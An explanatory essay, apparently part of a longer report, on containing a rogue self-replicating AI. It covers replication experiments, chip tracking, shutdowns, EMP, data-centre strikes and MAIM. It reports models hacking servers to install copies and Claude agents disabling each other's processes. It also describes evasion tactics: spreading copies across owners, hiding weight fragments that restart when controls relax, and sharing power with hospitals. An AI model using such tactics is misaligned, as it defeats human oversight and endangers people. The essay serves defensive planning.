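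*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that a system must copy to reproduce itself: the weights, the prompt that gives the model its task, and the harness, the ordinary software that lets a model run commands and use tools. The model also needs access to the file that contains its weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model can't normally read its own weights, so it can't copy itself the way a program copies a file. But an agent that works on the computer where its weights are stored could copy them and start a new instance.

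### Counting the copies

Suppose the system has copies at *n* sites and people destroy each site with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.95, the chance is about 0.60 for ten sites and 0.08 for fifty. To have a 95% chance of destroying all fifty, people would need a chance of about 99.9% at each site.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

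| Case | Chance of destroying every site |
|---|---|
| 10 independent sites | 60% |
| 10 sites, with a 70% chance that the list of sites is complete | 42% |
| 10 sites, where the first strike warns the other nine and cuts the success rate there to 80% | 13% |
| 50 independent sites | 8% |
| 50 sites in five groups, where each group of ten falls or survives together | 77% |

Destroying every site is easier when sites fail together. In the last row, five companies might run ten sites each, and each company could shut down its ten with one command. A system trying to survive would therefore be safer if its copies were spread among many owners.

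People could also strike again. If they find the survivors and attack them with the same success rate before any new copies are made, the chance of clearing all fifty independent sites rises from 8% to 88%. If each surviving copy has turned into *m* copies by the next strike, the number of copies shrinks on average only when *m* is less than 20. At exactly twenty, each strike would destroy 95% of the copies, but on average the system would replace them all before the next strike.

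Striking again doesn't help against a site that is missing from the list. Two search teams could estimate how many sites they have missed by comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 30 sites, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The first team has found 15 of the second team's 20 sites, so it has probably found about three-quarters of all the sites. That puts the total at about 40, of which the teams have found 35. Ecologists count fish in a lake this way, but an AI, unlike a fish, could choose its hiding places to spoil the estimate. If it has hidden five copies especially well, both teams will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

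Stopping the system may not require destroying every site. Suppose only ten of the fifty have chips powerful enough to run the model and the rest just store its weights. An attack would then have a 60% chance of destroying all ten and stopping the system, but anyone who moved a stored copy to a suitable computer could start it again.

### Emotet and Maersk

Police have more experience removing criminal software from computers around the world than removing AI. The criminal program Emotet spread by email and gave other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its control servers, which were part of a network of several hundred machines. Infected computers accepted updates from those servers, so the police sent an update that made Emotet delete itself in April. In November, researchers found a new version arriving on computers already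 infected by TrickBot, another such program.

The police had removed nearly every running copy of Emotet, but somebody still had the code and a way to distribute it. A stored copy of an AI model's weights would play the same role as that code.

In June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread through the network of the shipping company Maersk. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that store who may log in to what. They constantly copied one another's data, which protected Maersk if one failed, but NotPetya wiped all but one of them at about the same time. The remaining one was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so staff flew it to Britain. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days.

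If each of the 150 servers had an independent 5% chance of surviving, Maersk could have expected seven or eight to survive. The failures were not independent, and only one server survived, by luck, but it was enough for Maersk to recover. An AI with many synchronised copies could be just as vulnerable to a single flaw. But software can't erase a disk that is switched off, which is why NotPetya missed the server in Ghana, and people trying to destroy the AI would face the same problem.

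Large AI models are much harder to hide than Emotet was. Malware may take up less than a megabyte and run on almost any office computer. The largest open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested needed two H100s, which are data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At full load the two chips draw about 1.4 kilowatts, or 34 kilowatt-hours a day, which is more than a typical American home uses.

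Copying such a model also creates a lot of network traffic. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every newly hacked computer would be extremely conspicuous. At a gigabit per second, each transfer would take more than 13 minutes. But most companies' networks also carry large backups, so someone has to be looking for unusual transfers to notice the copying.

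An open-weight model doesn't always need to copy its weights from one victim to the next. Air and colleagues found that in a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face's public site, where large downloads are normal. Eradicating such a model is close to hopeless because anyone may have a copy.

### Evidence that models can copy themselves

In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, analysed "rogue replication", in which AI agents obtain money and computers, spread, and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, but this was a judgement about what future agents might do. Later tests have measured some of the abilities involved.

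The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on separate parts of the job, such as passing an identity check or buying computing power. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to those computers.

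AISI considered these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests are simplified, some use imitation banks and cloud providers, and a real system would have to complete every step in order without anybody noticing. A model with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI therefore concludes that a model that can't do every part probably can't replicate, but one that can do each part separately might still fail at the whole. The tested models are also out of date. AISI listed no newer replication test among its posts up to 26 October 2026, though it had tested much newer models on cyberattacks.

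Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, told each model they tested to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there.

| Model carrying out the task | Weights it copied | Success when it tried | Success counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 81% | 73% |
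| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months. But the Claude and GPT models ran on their companies' computers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 could install a model on somebody else's server, not how often it could escape from Anthropic, which would also require stealing its own weights.

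In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and set up a copy in the United States. That copy set up another in Finland, which set up one in India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. If every copy made another at that pace, the number of copies would double every 54 minutes and reach 67 million within a day, but a shortage of vulnerable computers with the right chips would stop the growth much sooner.

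The chain was also less reliable than that run suggests. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If each copy gets one attempt, the chance of completing all three steps is about one in a thousand. To keep spreading at a 6% success rate, each copy would have to make at least 17 attempts on average, and each failed attempt could alert somebody.

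Air and colleagues gave every target a single, fairly easy weakness and no defences. O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects the results to look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiment supports him on how fast models are improving, but it can't show how long copies would last once people started looking for them. The models were also told to replicate, so it's unclear whether they would try without instructions.

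Smaller models could make the shortage of chips less of an obstacle. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be only months away from spreading among poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do each step of spreading but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some of the security. Anthropic pointed out that such a system couldn't be switched off from one central place.

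A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes even if each parameter is stored in half a byte, and a cheap TV box may have only two to four gigabytes of memory. The model would have to be much smaller or run across several devices, and the connections between them would slow it down. Anthropic also expects such systems to replicate slowly. They might be very hard to eradicate but too weak to plan much.

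A capable model's best hiding place may be an AI company's own data centre. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which relays a TechCrunch report, cites Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks unauthorised copying may be most likely inside a facility that already has everything needed to run powerful models. Such a data centre has the chips, power and software, and heavy use there looks normal. The company can switch off an unauthorised copy, but first has to find it among the thousands of jobs on its computers.

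### Tracing copies to chips

If a capable model needs special chips, people can search for the chips instead of copies of the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) assesses how ready the technology for this is. The paper is about governments that want to halt AI development, but the same measures would narrow a search for a rogue system. It rates a measure's readiness "high" if no technical obstacle remains, "medium" if the measure needs significant work, and "low" if it lacks even a working prototype.

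| Measure | Readiness | What it could tell people searching for copies |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High | Who received the chips |
| Periodic inspections of data centres | High | Whether the chips are still there |
| Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium | Where nearly all large models can run |
| Chips that report their own location | Low | Where a resold or stolen chip is now |
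| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low | Whether a small model is running at home |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low | Which machines could run stolen weights at all |

People have an advantage when the model is large. They can use a register of chips to find a limited number of buildings, then confirm what is running there through electricity use and inspections. The register would be much less useful against a model that fits on a gaming computer. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer machines from monitoring, unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little computing power.

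A register that covers 99% of a million chips still misses 10,000, enough to run 5,000 copies of a model that needs two chips. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to start soon, because it gets harder the longer governments wait. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show what it is computing. In July 2026, OpenAI knew where its computers were but still took days to find the last active version of the models that had attacked Hugging Face.

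### Programs that fight programs

People could also use software against the copies. Vermeer considers two kinds of program for this and calls both speculative, though he thinks they are more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or a global internet shutdown.

Vermeer credits his RAND colleague Edward Geist with the idea of digital vermin, programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations. The aim would be to leave the rogue AI too little processing power to work with, which wouldn't require finding it. If nine vermin processes shared a computer equally with one AI process, the AI would get a tenth of the processing time. The vermin would also slow any other program on that computer, including a hospital's records system.

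The vermin would have to break into computers, establish themselves there and change their own code fast enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Those abilities would also make them hard for people to remove. Vermeer would ideally build in a kill switch, but the AI might find and use it.

A hunter/killer AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need to be as skilled as the rogue AI at breaking into computers, and it would have to stay under human control while fighting an opponent that adapts. Vermeer suspects that it may not be able to both win and stay under control, because the restrictions that keep it safe could make it lose. The hunter's main advantage is that people could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only the computing power it could steal.

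The hunter would also make mistakes. Suppose one computer in 10,000 contains a copy, and the hunter detects 99% of the copies and wrongly attacks 0.1% of clean computers. Among ten million computers, it would delete 990 copies, miss ten and damage about 10,000 clean computers. The ten remaining copies might be enough for the system to spread again.

Such a rescue has gone wrong before, with a much simpler program. In August 2003, a worm called Welchia broke into Windows computers, removed another worm called Blaster and tried to install the security update that would keep Blaster out. But Welchia produced so much traffic while searching for more computers to infect that it disrupted networks.

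AI agents have also attacked each other without anyone asking them to. SecurityWeek reports an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model had to convert one shared program into three different programming languages. At first, none were told about the others. Over four hours, each concluded that the others were blocking its work on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival processes, and some of the agents' software copied itself. This suggests that an AI can find and stop another AI's processes on a computer they share. It also shows how easily an AI doing this could mistake an ordinary program for a hostile one.

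Gruetzemacher thinks hunter/killer programs would be more useful after containment than during it, because people can cut off a system's computers or power faster than the programs can. People would still need a way to remove the remaining copies, since lifting the containment measures too early could let the AI spread again. He describes how an AI might prepare by hiding pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that would monitor the news for signs that people were relaxing the measures and then restart the AI from those pieces.

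A copy split into pieces is fragile, however. If the weights are split into 100 pieces, each stored on three devices, and people later wipe or throw away half of the devices, the chance that every piece survives is less than one in 500,000. With ten devices for each piece, it is about 91%. The AI would therefore have to hide a thousand copies to be reasonably likely to come back, and people who found some of them would learn what to look for on other devices.

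Gruetzemacher says replacing the network and computing equipment would give people nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone. He doubts anyone would do it unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's existence.

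## Cutting the power, data centres and networks the system needs

People who can't find every copy of an AI may still be able to cut off what the copies need. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI depends on: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. He thinks an AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough to sustain it in one region. The list is roughly in order of how much shutting down each kind would harm people, starting with the least harmful.

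In his framework, people first contain the AI by cutting enough of this infrastructure to stop it from acting freely and spreading. They then remove the AI and restore what they cut. They could restore some things before the AI is removed, for example by switching the power back on while the networks stay disconnected.

Gruetzemacher wants people to prepare so that otherwise "impossible" recoveries become "extremely costly" instead. Power plants would have physical shutdown switches that no software can override, and two people on site would have to authorise a restart. Robots would stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their permission to run.

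He sorts containment measures into three classes.

| Class | What people would shut down | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Systems at one site at most | The site's owner and customers |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, fleets of robots | Everyone who relies on those services |
| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Probably billions of people, through the loss of medical care, food and water |

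Gruetzemacher suggests that people should use a class of measures only when the AI is doing about as much damage as the measures would. This test is easier to apply to damage that has already happened than to damage an AI might do next week. If people wait until the damage reaches that level, they may lose the chance to act.

His automatic circuit breakers for accidents would work like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. He generally wouldn't let an automatic device black out a country, because a false alarm would then cause a catastrophe. He might make an exception if people can no longer carry out the shutdown themselves.

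### One building

The smallest useful measure is to cut the power to one data centre. If the only instance of the remote warehouse AI runs there, this stops the whole system. But data centres have backup power, so the system may keep running for a long time after the line from the grid is cut.

Suppose a data centre draws ten megawatts and stores enough diesel for 48 hours. At about four kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre, that is 120,000 litres. Each 30,000-litre tanker delivery adds 12 hours, so people outside also have to turn the tankers away. The AI could make the fuel last longer by shutting down every other customer's programs. If that cut the site's consumption to one megawatt, the original 120,000 litres would last 20 days.

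An operator inside the building with the right keys can disconnect the computers from both the grid and the generators by hand within minutes. The electricity company can't do that from outside, so the operator's cooperation matters more than the company's. Disconnecting the computers also cuts off the data centre's other customers, some of whom may have nothing to do with AI.

This measure works best during what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the short time after a capable AI has escaped human control but before it has set up copies elsewhere. He doubts that people will often need to shut down exactly two or three data centres. An AI that has escaped one building has probably spread to many others, so if shutting down one site isn't enough, people may have to shut down dozens in several countries. The window could be much shorter than the 11 days OpenAI took to begin halting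 its tests in July 2026.

### An electromagnetic pulse

Vermeer considers what the United States could quickly do on its own about an AI that has already spread around the world. His most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, which would create sudden high voltages in wires and might destroy the electronics connected to them.

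The field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to create 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could permanently damage small components. A building with metal siding and no windows provides about 20 decibels of shielding, which cuts the field to a tenth and the voltage across the same antenna to 50 volts. Concrete and masonry block less than metal but still weaken the field considerably, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the materials and design of large computing facilities may shield them especially well.

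Each pulse would also cover a limited area. A warhead that explodes less than 100 kilometres up can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 of them, a circle with a radius of about 180 kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it with a strong field would take 15 million ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations. The attacker would also have to wait between detonations for the atmosphere to recover, and Vermeer doesn't know how long.

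People would need fewer warheads if they knew where the AI was running, but then they could cut the power to those sites instead, which Vermeer would prefer. A pulse is most useful when people don't know where the AI is, which is also when it takes the most detonations.

The other nuclear powers might believe they were under attack and retaliate. Long cables pick up more energy from a pulse than short ones, so the electricity grid could be badly damaged even if computers inside buildings survived. People would lose the power and communications they needed to keep fighting, while the AI might still have shielded robots and backups. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do to real equipment without setting one off. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option.

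### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would be less destructive. It is meant to stop an AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer looks at three ways to attempt it and finds serious obstacles to each.

One way to shut down the internet is to interfere with the routing system, through which networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone networks withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of the companies that run these networks are outside the United States, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. Monitoring systems might also detect the change and reverse it automatically.

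The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is easier for the United States to reach. Twelve organisations run its root servers, the machines at the top of the system. Nine of these organisations are based in US territory, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all twelve shut their servers down, stored copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to use the internet, but an AI might use the numerical addresses instead.

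Disconnecting the physical links would be the most thorough method. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites in many countries. A small number of sites carry a large share of the traffic, so cutting only those would slow the internet greatly, but private links and satellites would keep some of it working.

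Slowing the internet would hinder an AI from copying itself much more than from coordinating its copies. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, an AI can send a 100-gigabyte model in 80 seconds. If people reduce the connection to a thousandth of that speed, the transfer takes about 22 hours, but a ten-kilobyte list of instructions still takes less than a hundredth of a second. To stop an AI from coordinating its copies, people would have to cut nearly every connection.

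Even a complete shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it. Surviving copies would keep running wherever they had power, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

Vermeer's options are so drastic partly because he considers only what one country could do at short notice. He thinks governments that plan together beforehand could use more targeted measures, such as coordinated local and national shutdowns.

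### Drones over the Gulf

Attacks on data centres have already happened, although nobody was trying to stop an AI. In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Another drone came down near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

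The expected recovery time kept getting longer.

| Date in 2026 | What AWS told its customers | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Recovery will be "prolonged" | Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) |
| 30 April | Restoring operations will take several months | Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) |
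| Mid-September | It can't restore access in Bahrain or in one of three zones in the UAE; the next update on Bahrain will come in early 2027 | The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* |

Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers lost their data permanently. Cloud companies try to prevent this by grouping their data centres into availability zones. A customer who keeps copies in two zones can keep operating if one zone fails. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this protection failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

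A few hits therefore put large, modern data centres out of action for more than six months. This is strong evidence that people can destroy such buildings, but much weaker evidence that they could destroy an AI system running in them. AWS lost one zone in Bahrain in March and a second in April. It advised its customers to leave after the first loss, and most moved to other regions before the second. An AI that had computers elsewhere to run on would need minutes or hours to move.

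However, AWS wanted its customers to move elsewhere and helped them do it. An AI would have to find its own computers in another region and move there without anyone stopping it. If it failed, the same thing could happen to it as happened to data that existed only in the damaged zones.

The attacks also disrupted operations at some banks, which used the same cloud services as everyone else. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site and that Iranian state media claimed its destruction. The UAE is considering underground data centres for a large AI project and may spread its facilities out. Those changes would protect banks and hospitals in another war but would also make it harder to shut down an AI by force.

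### Sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could stop a dangerous AI before anyone finishes building it, because data centres are vulnerable to sabotage. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither nuclear power dares to attack first. Each state would know that rivals would sabotage its AI project if it tried to use AI to dominate them or risked losing control of the system.

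The sabotage would escalate in steps. States would first spy on a rival's project, then secretly interfere with its software or chips. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply. Missile strikes and a wider conflict would come last. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary, but they still want governments to build large AI data centres far from cities.

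A state probably could not protect its AI project from attack. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

A rival state might act when the AI's owner would not. It wouldn't lose money during the shutdown as the owner would, and it may fear the AI more than it fears angering the owner. However, MAIM is designed mainly to stop people from building an AI. Stopping one that is already running is harder, because training a leading model takes a great many chips working together, while each finished copy needs only a few. In Karnofsky's example of 300 million copies, sabotage that destroyed 99% of the computing power would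 still leave enough to run three million.

The delay to training might not last long either. If a country doubles its computing power every year, it needs 3.3 years to recover from losing 90% of it, because 2^3.3 is about 10. It might recover faster if its chip factories survived and its government treated the losses as an emergency.

The proposal to bomb data centres is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called for an international halt to advanced AI development and wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that violated it. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, such enforcement assumes that other states can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in a way that prevents smarter-than-human AI. If detecting the progress takes three months and agreeing on an attack takes another month, the attack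 helps only if the project was more than four months from success when it made that progress. Better software could also bring the project closer to success without any change visible to satellites.

Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM doesn't work like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack first, on uncertain evidence about a computer program. Wildeford also thinks a country that falls behind in AI could probably protect its nuclear weapons well enough to keep deterring its rivals, and could steal a leading model. If he is right, that country has less reason to risk a war over a rival's data centre.

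In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics. They argue that powerful states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and that agreed limits could make those threats less dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for clear rules between governments, but it doesn't show that sabotage would come in time. Sabotage also wouldn't help much if the AI had already left the monitored data centre.

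Striking first remains controversial. According to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry from September 2026 in a database of AI incidents, the think tank CNAS suggested attacking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence first. The entry also reports that critics widely called the suggestion reckless.

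### What people would lose

People and AI systems use much of the same infrastructure. A blackout that stops a data centre can also stop water pumps, refrigerators and medical equipment. Food deliveries depend on networks for orders and payments. Gruetzemacher warns that disruptions lasting only days could cause severe shortages, and that losing natural gas in winter could be especially dangerous in cold countries. He compares the harm from a shutdown with the harm from an AI, but doesn't estimate how many people would die from either.

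He argues that governments can reduce the cost of a shutdown by preparing supplies of food, medicine and backup power in advance. Leaders would then be more willing to order one. Suppose an AI threatens to do $10 trillion of damage and a shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing it. If the shutdown costs $200 billion, it is worthwhile once the chance that the threat is real reaches 200 ÷ (0.5 × 10,000) = 4%. If preparation cuts the cost to $50 billion, a 1% chance is enough. The example leaves out deaths, which would probably matter more to leaders.

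Preparation could also discourage an AI from trying to take over, because a threat to cut the power is more credible if people can live without electricity for a while. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this might not work on every system. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may take a large risk anyway.

The main difficulty with backup power is that it runs out. A hospital with enough fuel for three days can get through a brief shutdown, but finding every copy of an AI could take much longer. OpenAI needed ten days in July 2026, even on its own computers. If people restored the power after three days to save the hospital's patients, they might restore it to the AI as well.

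Engineers could avoid some of the deaths from a shutdown by restoring power selectively. If they can supply a hospital and a water plant without supplying the data centre next door, the shutdown can last longer with fewer deaths. Not every grid allows this, and an AI that controls the grid's switches could interfere. Engineers would need switches they can operate by hand and enough trained people to reach them.

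Some backups would help the AI, such as the generators that keep data centres running. Hospital generators don't have this problem. Extra network links help the emergency services, but they also help copies of an AI communicate with each other. Governments therefore have to choose carefully what they protect. Stored food is a good choice because it helps people but is of no use to software. Gruetzemacher says that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but that no state has acted on their findings.

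### With and without human suppliers

Vermeer assumes that the AI in his scenario can survive and function without human maintainers. He doesn't argue that such an AI exists or soon will, and Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when one might. But whether the AI needs human maintainers affects which measures would work.

| Measure | AI that needs human suppliers | AI with its own power plants and factories |
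|---|---|---|
| Refusing to supply parts | Weakens it over years | No effect |
| Cutting the public grid | Stops it when its backups run out | Little effect, though people still suffer |
| Cutting the internet | Hinders copying and coordination | The same, unless it has its own links |
| Attacking its sites | Stops it if people find them all | Stops it if people find them all and can get past its defences |

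Refusing to supply parts is the slowest of these methods. If a tenth of an AI's chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, it still has more than half of them after six years. Power is a much better target because an AI stops running as soon as it loses power. An AI that depends on the grid has a reason not to cause a blackout, since it would lose its own power.

If an AI doesn't need people, turning off the public grid would hurt the defenders and leave the AI running. A nuclear electromagnetic pulse would do the same if the AI has shielded its equipment and people haven't shielded theirs. The defenders would have to attack the AI's own infrastructure instead.

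That infrastructure would be hard to hide. To run a ten-megawatt data centre on solar power alone, an AI would need panels that produce about 50 megawatts in full sun, because their average output is only about a fifth of that. The panels would cover about a square kilometre, and the site would also need large batteries. Chip factories would be even bigger and need materials from many places. People could spot such sites from the air and destroy them without cutting the power to any city, if they acted before the AI could defend the sites.

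An AI that expected people to try cutting its power might stay on the public grid even if it could generate its own electricity. As long as it shared a power supply with hospitals, people would have to weigh any attempt to cut that supply against patients' lives.
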